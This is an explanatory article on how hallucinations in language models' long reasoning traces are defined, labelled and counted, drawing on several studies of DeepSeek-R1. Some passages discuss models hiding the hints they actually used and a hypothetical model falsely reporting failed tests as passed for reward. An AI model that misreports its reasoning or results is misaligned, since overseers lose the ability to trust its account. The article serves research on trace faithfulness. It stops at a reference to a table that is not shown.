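# Hallucination in long reasoning traces and why it is hard to measure

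## What a reasoning trace is and what counts as a hallucination in it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long intermediate text before it answers a question. That text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of words. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made the format common. A typical trace restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it, and often drops it and tries another. People read traces to find out how the model reached an answer, and safety researchers read them to catch misbehavior.

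Some of the content in a trace is false or made up, such as a theorem with the wrong conditions, a court case that never took place, or the wrong remainder for a division. Such content is usually called hallucination. Researchers have counted hallucinations in models' answers for years. Counting them in traces is harder because a trace is much longer than an answer and contains many ideas that the model later rejects. One mistake can also lead to many more, and companies often do not show the trace.

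### From question to trace to answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as T, A = M(x, C), where a model M takes a prompt x and some context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. The formula doesn't show that the model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. By the time the model reaches the answer, the trace is part of its input, so an early mistake can lead to errors much later.

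A model generates a reasoning trace the same way it generates other text, so whatever makes it invent a citation in an answer can also make it invent one in a trace. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and the chat models that developers build them from.

What sets reasoning models apart is their training. According to Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, the dominant recipe has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning it produces its own attempts, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely in future. The reward can come from several places:

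- An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole output.
- A process reward model scores each reasoning step.
- A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule, such as a comparison of the final number with an answer key or a run of the finished code against tests.

DeepSeek-R1 showed how far verifiable rewards can go, and other developers widely adopted them. These rewards take little computation and are hard to dispute, but an answer key checks only the final answer. Suppose the right answer is 12. One trace derives it correctly. Another misstates a formula, then makes a sign error that happens to cancel the first mistake, and also arrives at 12. Both receive full reward, so training makes both kinds of text more likely, including the wrong formula. A third trace makes forty sound statements but gets the last line wrong, so it receives no reward.

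Outcome-based training indirectly discourages false statements in the trace, since they tend to lead to wrong answers. That link is probably fairly strong in mathematics. It should be much weaker in law or history, where a model may have already learned the answer in earlier training and can give it correctly even if the trace is full of false statements. Scoring each step catches some of the errors that outcome-based training misses, though a step scorer can still accept a valid deduction from a false premise.

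### Supported by what?

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, defines hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. Wang and colleagues define it as plausible output that is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts. A claim that nobody can confirm or refute is a hallucination under the first definition, because it lacks support, but not under the second, because it isn't inconsistent with anything.

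Yu and colleagues' definition is more useful for traces because it requires the evaluator to name the standard first. Suppose a model must answer using only a museum's leaflet. The museum opened in 1935, but the leaflet gives only opening hours.

- *Factuality* is whether a claim is true. "The museum opened in 1953" fails.
- *Source faithfulness* is whether the supplied material supports the claim. "The museum opened in 1935" is true and still fails, because the leaflet contains no founding date.
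- *Process faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. A visitor asks, "It's closed on Mondays, right?" The model agrees, and its trace walks carefully through the timetable. If the model would have agreed whatever the timetable contained, the trace fails, even if the museum really is closed on Mondays.

The standard also determines what a missing source means. In the leaflet task, a claim without support in the leaflet is a failure, but a claim is not false just because an open search finds no source for it. Yu and colleagues give such claims a third label, "unknown", and insist that it does not count as a pass.

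Reading a trace alongside the right documents can settle the first two questions but not process faithfulness, because the museum trace looks the same whether or not the timetable affected the answer. Testing process faithfulness requires changing something and checking whether the answer changes. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and the traces that omitted it were longer on average. Extra outcome-based training raised Claude's rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. Anthropic cautions that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, so harder tasks might require models to write out more of their real reasoning.

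In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful readers could make a good guess about the faithfulness of a single trace. They used over a thousand traces from four models, mostly small chat models told to reason step by step. They concede that the model's internal path is unobservable, so their two annotators looked for visible symptoms, such as a skipped step or a conclusion that reverses without explanation. The annotation instructions separate faithfulness from correctness, so a trace with no errors can be unfaithful, and a trace with a wrong calculation can be faithful if that calculation produced the answer.

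The counts support the separation. Of 790 traces that ended in a correct answer, the annotators judged 185 unfaithful, and of 393 that ended in a wrong answer, they judged 189 faithful. The labels themselves are open to question, however. In one published example, about the origin of the word "coma", the trace derives the word from Greek, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and picks the right option. The annotators marked it unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is unclear what it overturned. Labels of this kind record whether a trace looks like a rationalisation, which is useful but weaker evidence than an experiment with hints.

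### A wrong remainder and what came of it

Yu and colleagues show how one error carries forward by working through a trace from the same collection. The question asks for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The usual shortcut is to replace each factor with its own remainder (its residue), multiply the remainders, and take the remainder again. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, 1024 leaves a remainder of 1, written 1024 mod 33 = 1. The other factors leave 24, 27 and 30. The product 1 × 24 × 27 × 30 is 19,440, which leaves a remainder of 3, the correct answer.

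The trace incorrectly gives 1024 mod 33 as 29 in its third step. It then produces three more wrong residues, uses them in later products, and ends at 27. Yu and colleagues use this example to distinguish three kinds of fault.

An **unsupported premise** is a starting point without any basis. This trace has none, since 1024 and 33 both appear in the question. If the model had copied 1024 as 1042 and then divided correctly, the error would be in the premise, and fixing it would require going back to the question.

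An **invalid inference** is a bad step from good inputs. The 29 is one, and the cure is to redo the division.

**Propagation** occurs when later steps reuse an earlier error. A product that uses the incorrect 29 as a factor is wrong even if the multiplication is correct. Correcting the 29 where it first appears does not correct the products already calculated from it.

Correcting the 29 alone would not fix the answer either. If it had been the only error in the trace, the calculation would have ended at 21, so several mistakes together produced the 27. One could defend counting one hallucination in the trace (the first error), four (the wrong residues), or more if every product calculated from those residues also counts.

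An error propagates only when a later error depends on it, so two wrong steps in a row are not enough. In a second trace from the survey, the task is to decide which pairs of three statements are enough to identify the number 43. The trace correctly shows that statements I and II suffice, and that I and III do. Step 8 contains the false claim that II and III also suffice, although both establish only that the two digits differ by 1. Nothing later in the trace uses this claim, so it is an invalid inference without propagation. The option chosen at the end also contradicts the trace's valid results, and would do so even if step 8 were deleted.

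Tracking dependence requires knowing which claims rest on which. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, turn each trace from a logic puzzle into a graph of claims and dependencies. They find that models with the same accuracy or the same token count can have quite different reasoning structures. Logic puzzles make this easier because a program can verify the claims. In ordinary prose, someone has to decide which claims are linked, and Yu and colleagues warn that treating every neighbouring step as dependent makes an isolated error look as if it had propagated.

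### False sentences that belong there

Reasoning traces are supposed to contain some false sentences. Hu and colleagues describe the common pattern as a loop in which the model proposes a path, develops it, then checks it and perhaps turns back. Developers have trained models to do this. In O1-journey, an open attempt to reproduce o1, researchers built trees of reasoning steps, scored each step for correctness, and wrote out routes that follow a wrong branch and then backtrack. A model trained on these examples learns to write the error as well as the correction.

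This makes for a hard borderline, and at least three sorts of sentence sit on it.

A model may state a guess and then withdraw it, as in "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Wait, no, it is Canberra." The first sentence is false and had no support when the model wrote it, so it is a hallucination under a strict definition. But no later step uses it, and an evaluator who counts it penalises the self-checking that reasoning traces are meant to encourage. Ignoring withdrawn claims is also risky, because the model can reuse them. A trace might retract the value 29 in one line and multiply by 29 three lines later. The annotator therefore has to read to the end of the trace before labelling the sentence.

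A supposition made for the sake of argument is different, because it asserts nothing. For example, a famous proof that there are infinitely many primes begins, "Suppose there are only finitely many primes." But traces seldom mark where a supposition ends, so "so this list is complete" twenty lines later could be part of the supposition or an actual claim.

A hedged statement can contain an error even when the doubt is appropriate. An example is "I think the treaty dates from 1848, but I'm not certain," when the treaty dates from 1846. It seems more sensible to judge such a statement by what follows it than to let the hedge excuse the error. If later steps use 1848 in a calculation, they treat the date as established. Even with a rule like that, two careful annotators will disagree on some of these sentences.

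So whether a sentence is false doesn't determine whether it is a hallucination. The supposition about primes is false but isn't a hallucination. If the museum's leaflet misprints the closing time, a trace that copies the misprint is false but faithful to its source. The founding date of 1935 in the leaflet task is true but still a hallucination. A fact-checker that looks up each sentence separately would get all three wrong.

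None of these labels measures harm. Yu and colleagues point out that a long failed branch can be harmless if the model discards it before answering, while an unsupported premise can be serious even if nothing in the trace uses it. For example, a reader might copy a made-up drug dose from the trace.

### Hallucination and deception

Yu and colleagues use the word deception only when there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. They note that a false, persistent or self-contradictory answer is not such evidence. To look for it in a trace, researchers could change the model's incentives or the information it has, then check whether the false claim changes accordingly. If a model reports a failed test as passed only when a failure would reduce its reward, that begins to look strategic. Writing 29 for 1024 mod 33, by contrast, is an error with no apparent benefit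 to the model.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) instead places hallucination and strategic deception in a single taxonomy, which sorts them by how goal-directed the behaviour is, what the model misrepresents, and whether it does so through fabrication, omission or misleading emphasis. Its survey of 50 benchmarks finds that most test for fabrication. The two schemes differ more in vocabulary than in the evidence they require, since both need more than a false sentence to establish that the model was being strategic. However, counting hallucinations can miss omissions, because a trace that never mentions the hint in Anthropic's experiment may contain no false sentences.

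### Three ways to state a rate

Even when an evaluator has a reliable label for every claim, the choice of how to report the result can change which model appears worse. In an invented example, trace A contains 200 claims, of which 4 are false, and trace B contains 20 claims, of which 1 is false.

| Measure | Trace A | Trace B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false claims | 4 | 1 | A |
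| False claims per claim | 2% | 5% | B |
| Contains at least one false claim | yes | yes | neither |

Each row is useful for a different purpose. The count matters to someone who has to correct the traces by hand. The rate per claim matters to someone deciding how far to trust a single claim. The per-trace figure is the one to use if any false claim disqualifies the whole trace.

The per-trace figure is also the most sensitive to length. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of getting any claim wrong, independently of the other claims. If one writes traces of 20 claims and the other writes traces of 200, about 18% of the first model's traces and 87% of the second's would contain an error. Real errors are not independent, as the wrong residues show, so these percentages only illustrate the effect of length. Whether longer reasoning leads to more errors is a separate and contested question.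 Yu and colleagues warn more generally that error rates from long and short answers are not directly comparable, because the amount of detail in an output changes how many claims there are to check.

The rate per claim has a weakness too, because it depends on how claims are counted. If half of trace A's 200 "claims" are remarks like "let me try another way", excluding them doubles its rate to 4% even though the trace is the same. Splitting sentences into smaller claims also changes the rate, since a single sentence can hold several arithmetic operations.

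### What the evaluator gets to see

Evaluators often don't have the trace, though everything so far assumes they do. A provider may disclose the full trace, a summary of it, or nothing. Yu and colleagues show the difference by examining the 1024 trace at each of these levels of disclosure.

With the full trace, a checker can redo the division at the third step, find the 29, and follow it into the later products. The checker can also compare the final answer with the reasoning. Here the two agree, which shows only that the answer follows from the mistake.

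A summary might mention modular arithmetic and a remainder of 27 but leave out the residues. The checker can then confirm that the summary matches the answer and test any claims the summary includes, but can't find where the calculation went wrong or whether later steps reused the error. With the answer alone, the checker can't even compare the answer with the reasoning.

In all three situations the checker can still work out the sum from the question and get 3, so an independent check can catch a wrong answer even when the trace is hidden. Hiding the trace does remove the evidence about how the answer went wrong, and Yu and colleagues insist that an evaluator record such missing evidence as unknown. Reporting zero errors would be uninformative if nobody could read the trace.

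This restriction is common. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used OpenAI models whose raw traces the company never exposes. The models generated between 1,700 and 3,500 billed tokens of hidden reasoning, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 tokens of visible output. The summary of the reasoning was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the study's three prompt settings. The researchers scored only the final assessments because even a non-empty summary may misreport the reasoning behind it. That was probably the right decision, but it means the study provides no evidence about hallucination in the hidden reasoning, which made up more than half of the text the models generated.

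### Who does the checking, and how to score the checker

A human annotator can take a good part of a day to work through a long trace, so most studies use software for at least some of the work. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade or annotate another model's text. Its verdicts can change with the set-up, and Yu and colleagues add that when the judge and the model that wrote the text come from the same family, their agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

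A *detector* is any automatic method that scores a trace or a step by how likely it is to contain a hallucination. Some detectors compare claims with a source, some read the model's internal activations, and some sample several answers and look for disagreement. Sampling would miss the 29 if the model made the same mistake every time.

To score a judge or a detector, researchers compare its flags with errors that humans have confirmed. Plain accuracy is misleading here because in trace A, with 4 false claims among 200, a method that flags nothing still classifies 98% of the claims correctly. *F1* avoids this by combining precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall, the share of real errors that the method finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the result runs from 0 to 1. If a trace holds 10 real errors and a method flags 8 passages,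 6 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. In trace A, the method that flags nothing scores 0, and one that flags all 200 claims scores about 0.04. F1 can also measure how far two human annotators' marks overlap, with one person's marks treated as the truth.

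## Reading 60 DeepSeek-R1 traces by hand

The most direct way to find hallucinations in a trace is to have people read it and mark them. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues did this with 60 DeepSeek-R1 traces in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026).

R1 had to turn a short written description of a system into a class diagram, a standard drawing in software design. The boxes are classes, the kinds of thing the software has to keep track of, such as customers and orders. The lines between boxes are relations, and the numbers on a line, called multiplicities, show how many of one thing can go with another. For example, one customer can have many orders. R1 writes the diagram as code in PlantUML, a text format that other software turns into a picture.

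Hand annotation is more likely to work here than in most tasks because an annotator can compare the trace with both the input description and the output code. Only some of the errors require judging the reasoning itself, and the annotators agreed much less on those.

### The task and the annotators

R1 attempted 20 exercises from teaching materials, each with a reference diagram of 5 to 11 classes. It did every exercise once at each of three temperatures: 0, 0.6 and 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token). The 60 traces averaged about 4,800 tokens and ranged from 506 to 9,632.

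Two researchers read 20 traces together. They noted each unsupported detail, self-contradiction and invalid construct, then merged their notes into a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them. One researcher and a master's student in computer science then each applied the codebook separately to the other 40 traces. They then discussed their disagreements until they had a single set of labels.

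An annotator has to keep the description, the model's changing plan, and the finished code in mind at once. Suppose the code links each order line to one product and the plan linked it to several. To call that a contradiction, the annotator needs the latest version of the plan, which may be thousands of tokens back and may have replaced two earlier ones.

The annotator must also distinguish invented details from reasonable elaboration. One exercise describes a doctor's office where receptionists enter "new patient information", without listing what that includes. R1's trace gave each patient a date of birth, and the annotators marked this as invented, though most human designers would probably have added one too. Under the codebook, every element the model commits to needs an explicit basis in the description, so even a sensible guess counts as a hallucination.

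### Eleven kinds of error

The codebook has eleven sub-types in three groups, which Rahmanian and colleagues call dimensions.

| Dimension | Sub-type | What the annotator marks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Faithfulness (description against trace) | Unsupported Entity | A class with no basis in the description |
| | Unsupported Relation | A link, or its direction or multiplicity, with no basis in the description |
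| | Over-specific Detail | An invented attribute, data type, operation or number |
| | Missed Requirement | A required element that appears nowhere in the trace |
| Code Faithfulness (trace against code) | Dropped Step | A planned element missing from the code |
| | Fabricated Code | An element of the code that was never in the plan |
| | Contradiction | A number, direction or type that differs between plan and code |
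| | Structural Mismatch | A different construct in the code, such as an attribute in place of a planned class |
| Reasoning Quality (trace alone) | Speculative Branch | A hedged alternative with no evidence from the description |
| | Goal Drift | A decision made for looks or neatness |
| | Tool Misuse | Diagram notation with the wrong meaning or syntax |

In one exercise, a movie shop rents and sells films, and "when a movie is not available it is ordered". R1's trace raised the possibility that the shop would order it from a supplier, and added two classes, Supplier and RestockOrder. The description mentions neither, so the annotators marked an Unsupported Entity. But the trace introduces both with "we might need", and a hedged addition without evidence also fits the definition of a Speculative Branch, so two careful people could put this passage in different dimensions.

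Rahmanian and colleagues illustrate a Speculative Branch with an exercise about a factory. R1 proposes a Factory class linked to many machines, then decides that a single factory doesn't need a class. It then considers that the system might one day cover several factories, but finally omits the class "for simplicity". The annotators object that the description gave no explicit evidence for a Factory class. But R1 attributes the words "a factory has several machines" to the description. The class had some basis if that quotation is accurate. If R1 made it up, that seems worse than indecision.

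The factory passage is also a borderline case because the model withdraws a claim. Under the codebook, a speculation still counts if the model retracts it with a reason, but it is treated as less severe. The published percentages count instances without weighting by severity, so they include some of the exploring and backtracking that developers train reasoning models to do.

Rahmanian and colleagues noticed that R1 would repeat part of the description word for word ("the problem says...") and then make a decision that the quoted words didn't support. They did not make this a category. In one trace, R1 repeated that requirements and systems are "work products" of a project, and concluded that both must be parts of the project that cannot exist without it. The annotators marked the resulting link as an Unsupported Relation. Software could easily search for such repetitions, but nobody has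 measured how many of them precede an error.

### What the annotators found

Code Faithfulness accounted for 48.2% of the errors, Prompt Faithfulness for 30.9% and Reasoning Quality for 20.9%. The most common sub-types were Contradiction (20.0%), Over-specific Detail (15.0%), Fabricated Code (14.0%) and Tool Misuse (13.1%). Speculative Branch made up only 4.5%. The averages Rahmanian and colleagues report for groups of traces imply about 421 errors in total, or seven per trace.

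Almost half of these errors are mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, not errors in the reasoning trace itself. If R1 plans an account with a number and a balance, but the code contains only the balance, the plan may still be sound. Excluding these Code Faithfulness errors leaves about 3.6 errors per trace, which better measures how much of the trace itself is unsupported or unsound.

Fixing the most common errors helped less than fixing some others in a small experiment that Rahmanian and colleagues ran with three other models on 13 new cases. Instructions based on Prompt Faithfulness and Reasoning Quality improved the diagrams by an average of 4 points on a 100-point scale. When the models also reviewed their code against their traces, the scores fell slightly for two models and rose slightly for one. This may be because making the code match a bad plan doesn't produce a good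 diagram, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison prompt was very short, so some of the 4-point gain may have come simply from giving the models more guidance.

### How far two readers agreed

The two annotators had a combined F1 of 81.79% before they discussed the 40 traces. A match required both of them to mark the same hallucination at the same place. F1 varied widely between the dimensions.

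F1 and the number of distinct instances let us calculate how many instances both people found. If both people found d instances and only one of them found another s, F1 is 2d / (2d + s). For Reasoning Quality, d + s is 116 and F1 is 61.90%, so d = 52 and s = 64. The same calculation works for the other rows.

| Dimension | Distinct instances | Found by both | Found by one | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
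| Code Faithfulness | 160 | 142 | 18 | 94.04% |
| Prompt Faithfulness | 107 | 71 | 36 | 79.78% |
| Reasoning Quality | 116 | 52 | 64 | 61.90% |

More than half of the suspected faults in the reasoning were therefore marked by only one of the two annotators, although both had the same codebook and text. Rahmanian and colleagues attribute the low figure to having nothing to compare the reasoning with. The definitions probably contribute too. An Unsupported Entity is always one class, so two annotators can count it the same way. But the definition of a Speculative Branch specifies no unit, so R1's wavering over the Factory class could count as one instance or four.

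High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, either. As an example of Fabricated Code, Rahmanian and colleagues present two relations that supposedly never appeared in the plan. But the plan excerpt printed with the example does contain one of them, the relation between machines and the workers who operate them, with the two classes in the opposite order. This is one case, but it comes from the dimension where the annotators agreed 94% of the time.

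### Agreement on steps that someone has already cut

Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on their own scheme, but their two annotators labelled 48 traces already cut into 334 steps, about seven per trace, so they didn't have to decide where an error began or ended. Yu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

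| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is this premise unsupported? | 0.653 |
| Is this inference invalid? | 0.730 |
| Does this step reuse an earlier error? | 0.858 |
| Does the answer contradict the trace? | 1.000 |

The perfect score is based on only four traces that contained a contradiction. The annotators also agreed on where the first error occurred, or that there was none, in 41 of the 48 traces.

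Kappa and F1 are closely related here. Ordinary kappa requires a count of the places that both annotators left unmarked, which nobody can count in running text. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in radiology, where radiologists report lesions but don't list every healthy spot. It proves that as the number of unmarked places grows, kappa approaches 2d / (2d + s), where d is the number of places both annotators marked and s is the number only one marked. This is the formula for F1, so the 61.90% is roughly equivalent to a kappa of 0.62.

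On that reading, Yu and colleagues' annotators agreed only slightly more on unsupported premises (0.653) than Rahmanian's did on Reasoning Quality, even though the steps were already divided for them. Using fixed units can by itself raise the agreement score. When Carpentier and colleagues compared two radiologists' readings of 84 children's scans, agreement was 0.820 for individual lesions. It rose to 0.919 for whether a child had any lesion, because disagreements about which lesion no longer counted. Agreement could be raised in the same way if two annotators object to different sentences within one step.

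Rahmanian's annotators found it easier to check support than soundness, while Yu and colleagues' annotators agreed more on invalid inferences than on unsupported premises. The tasks may explain this difference, since a class diagram exercise comes with a description to check against, and in mathematics an inference often has a definite right answer. Neither study shows that one type of error is always easier to label.

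### Estimating what both readers missed

An agreement score covers only the errors that at least one person found. Capture-recapture, an old method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many errors everyone missed. Polya (1976) applied it to misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading*.

Suppose one reader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same. If the second reader's b errors are a fair sample of all the errors, the first reader found about c/b of the total, so the total is about ab/c. Subtracting the errors that either reader found gives an estimate of the number both missed, (a − c)(b − c)/c, which is the formula in Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes*.

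For Reasoning Quality, c is 52, and the split of the 64 single finds between the two annotators is unknown. An even split gives the largest estimate of overlooked instances, 32 × 32 / 52, or about 20. A split of 50 and 14 gives about 13. By this estimate, the annotators together found at least 85% of the instances. The largest estimate is about 5 for Prompt Faithfulness and below 1 for Code Faithfulness.

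These numbers are reassuring, but they depend on the two annotators making their mistakes independently. Polya calls this independence an essential assumption, and it is unlikely to hold here. Both annotators searched for the same eleven things, so both were likely to miss a fault outside the codebook. Some faults are also harder for everyone to see.

For example, suppose the traces contain 100 easy errors, which each annotator has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each annotator would find about 90 errors, and about 65 of these would be found by both. The formula would give an estimate of about 10 errors missed by both, but the actual number would be about 85, nearly all of them hard.

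Researchers who use the method in other fields know this problem well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers of deaths at work, explains that the estimate comes out too low when a case in one register is more likely to be in the other, and that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, inspected by software professionals at NASA. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors (Rahmanian and colleagues had two annotators), and the underestimate could be substantial.

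False alarms distort the estimate in the opposite direction. The formula treats all 64 single finds as real errors, but some may be passages that an annotator marked by mistake. This seems to have happened fairly often. Before discussion, the annotators had marked 116 Reasoning Quality instances in 40 traces, but the final labels contain only about 88 in all 60. The annotators must therefore have withdrawn, merged or recategorized at least 28 of the original marks. If the 20 jointly read traces had faults at the same rate as the rest, the number is closer to 57, almost as many as the single finds.

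So the estimate of 20 could be much too low if both annotators tend to miss the same kinds of errors, or too high if some of what they flagged wasn't an error. Two annotators aren't enough to tell which. Planting known errors in the traces would help, provided they were as hard to spot as natural ones.

### The category nobody could define

While writing the codebook, Rahmanian and colleagues thought they saw circular reasoning in the traces. They left it out because the raters couldn't agree on where it started and stopped.

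Leaving out circular reasoning was a reasonable decision for a study that needed consistent labels, but a reader of the percentages could easily conclude that R1 doesn't do it. The omission also makes the agreement figures look better than they otherwise would, because the 61.90% covers only the faults that the study could define and excludes the category that caused the most trouble.

A trace can go round in circles in at least two ways, which is part of the difficulty. It may use its conclusion as a reason for that same conclusion, which is a logical fault. Or it may return to a question it has already answered, which wastes tokens but can catch a mistake. A long trace can do both over several pages, with other work in between, so even people who agree that something is wrong may mark different passages.

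Researchers can measure repetition without deciding whether it is a fault. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides R1's traces into a first "bloom" cycle, which produces an initial answer, and later "reconstruction" cycles, which go back over it. The paper measures the length of each cycle and, separately, how much the model ruminates. It finds that R1 can spend a long time in reconstruction without ruminating much. It also compares the cycles to a technique in which a model answers a question several times and checks whether the answers match. On that view, some of what looks circular is checking. These measurements can show that a trace keeps returning to the same point, but someone still has to judge whether the return added anything.

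This problem probably also affects other studies of traces. Faults with a clear location and a clear standard, such as a missing attribute, are easy to count and tend to stay in codebooks. Diffuse faults, such as a gradual shift in how the model interprets the question, are more likely to be dropped. Longer traces leave more room for diffuse faults, so the bias may grow with length.

### Two models in place of the annotators

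Rahmanian and colleagues automated the process for another 120 exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked suspected hallucinations in R1's traces and code, and GPT-4o confirmed or rejected each mark.

The dimensions stayed in the same order, with Code Faithfulness at 41.7%, Prompt Faithfulness at 37.0% and Reasoning Quality at 21.3%. But the models marked more errors than the human annotators had, and the most common type of Reasoning Quality error was different. In the hand-labelled set it was Tool Misuse, at 62.5%, and in the automated set it was Speculative Branch. R1 may have speculated more because the exercises were different, or the models may have flagged words like "maybe" more readily than people did. The similar totals for Reasoning Quality don't show which explanation is right.

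To check the automated labels, one of the researchers independently annotated 30 of the 120 traces. F1 between the researcher's labels and those from the pair of models was 87.60% for Code Faithfulness, 77.93% for Prompt Faithfulness and 81.60% for Reasoning Quality.

The last figure is surprising because it is about 20 points higher than the agreement between two humans on the same dimension. One explanation is that the researcher had by then settled on how to apply the codebook, and the models followed its written definitions closely. That would make the labels more consistent without making them more correct. No second human labeled those 30 traces, so we can't know whether another reader would have agreed with the researcher and the models.

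The set-up also misses any error that Claude overlooked, because GPT-4o could reject marks but not add them. The check on 30 traces can reveal these misses only if the human reader noticed them. Measuring how well models find errors in long traces in general would require a larger set of human labels.

### A newer model with a different pattern

Rahmanian and colleagues also ran the original 20 exercises once each on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent model, and labelled the traces by hand. Code Faithfulness fell to 5.8% of the errors, or six instances, and in each one the code reversed a multiplicity. Prompt Faithfulness rose to 56.7% and Reasoning Quality to 37.5%.

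Percentages can mislead here, because when one share falls sharply, the others must rise. Six instances make up 5.8% of the errors, so the total is about 104, and we can use it to compare the average number of errors per trace.

| Errors per trace | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Faithfulness | 2.17 | 2.95 |
| Reasoning Quality | 1.47 | 1.95 |
| Code Faithfulness | 3.38 | 0.30 |
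| All | 7.02 | 5.20 |

V4-Pro made fewer errors overall because it followed its own plans much more closely. But its plans contained more marked errors than R1's, about 4.9 per trace against 3.6. Unsupported Relations rose from roughly 0.4 per trace to about 1. Someone who checked only whether the code matched the reasoning would have seen a great improvement and missed the increase in plan errors.

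The comparison is too small to establish that V4-Pro reasons less carefully. It includes only 20 V4-Pro traces, all at a temperature of 1.0, while R1's average covers three temperatures. The study also gives no agreement score for these labels, and the earlier agreement scores suggest that a difference of half an error per trace in Reasoning Quality could easily come from disagreement between annotators.

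### Trace length and the number of errors

In the 60 hand-labelled R1 traces, longer traces did not have noticeably more errors. Rahmanian and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The correlation between trace length and errors was −0.011 (p = 0.934), so there was no sign of a steady trend. None of the three dimensions showed a significant trend on its own either.

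Rahmanian and colleagues sorted the traces by length into four groups of 15. The average number of errors was 6.20 in the shortest group, then 7.27, 8.67, and 5.93 in the longest. A rank correlation can't detect a rise followed by a fall, because the two cancel out. The researchers are right not to make much of this pattern with only 15 traces in each group, but it means the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that length has no effect.

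The test has other limits. Even if all 60 traces were independent, the result would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.25 in either direction. The traces aren't fully independent, since each exercise supplied three of them. The count also includes Code Faithfulness errors, whose number presumably depends more on diagram size than on reasoning length. Annotators may also overlook more errors in a trace of 9,000 tokens than in one of 900, which would hide a real increase.

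The test also counted errors per trace. If it had counted them per token, R1's longer traces would have looked more reliable than its shorter ones.

Exercises with more complex descriptions unexpectedly had fewer hallucinations (a significant correlation of −0.325), especially in Prompt Faithfulness (−0.375). The complexity score combines the number of sentences, words and distinct words, so it largely measures the description's length. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that a fuller description may leave the model less to invent. The evidence rule could also produce the correlation even if the model behaved no differently, because a longer description gives the annotator more phrases that might justify a class or a relation. If R1 adds a supplier to a shop, for example, whether that counts as a hallucination depends on whether the description mentions one.

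## Following one false claim through a trace

Rahmanian and colleagues' annotators marked each error where they saw it. Their marks don't show whether the model based a false claim on an earlier one, or whether it had dropped the claim by the end. To find out, someone has to follow individual claims through the trace, preferably on a subject where every claim is easy to check. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose the technical standards of the internet as their subject in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*.

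### Questions about internet standards

The standards appear in numbered public documents called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. An index lists each RFC's title, its date and any older RFC it replaces, so an annotator can settle most claims about an RFC by looking it up there.

Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write questions about RFCs and answer each question five times. Models and human reviewers then checked the answers against the documents. They collected two types of hallucinated case:

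- **Seen but unlearned.** The question is a plain lookup, such as the publication date of an RFC. A question qualified if at least four of the five answers were wrong and the answers were consistent with each other. Of 702 questions, 439 did.
- **Unseen or incorrect.** The question asks "why" something is so and contains three false facts. It qualified if at least four answers failed to correct all three. Of 863 questions, 484 did.

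The names are guesses about R1's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Anyone can check whether the question itself contains false facts, so "lookup" and "false-premise" are safer labels.

According to the paper, R1 resisted erroneous guidance in only 10.66% of cases. These are the 92 questions for which R1 corrected all three false facts in all five answers. Another 287 questions, a third of the total, met neither standard, presumably because R1 corrected the false facts in some answers but not in others.

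### What happens to a false claim

GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, split each trace into claims and marked the false ones. It then judged whether the reasoning model later accepted, corrected or rejected each one. Lu and colleagues also drew graphs of a few traces, with arrows from each claim to the claims it leads to, links where the model reflects on an earlier claim, and dead ends where it drops one. They divide reflection into feedback, in which recent steps support or undermine the earlier claim, and refinement, in which the model keeps the claim or revises it.

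One lookup question is which older document RFC 3866 replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in a directory protocol, but R1's trace presents it as a change to the rules for email Message-ID fields. The trace lists RFC 822 and RFC 1036 as possible answers, then gives a false title as fact. Next it describes what a web search would find and includes the opening of the supposed document, with an author, a date and the same false title. It ends with the wrong conclusion that RFC 3866 replaced nothing.

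The control traces in this table are correct answers to "why" questions without false facts.

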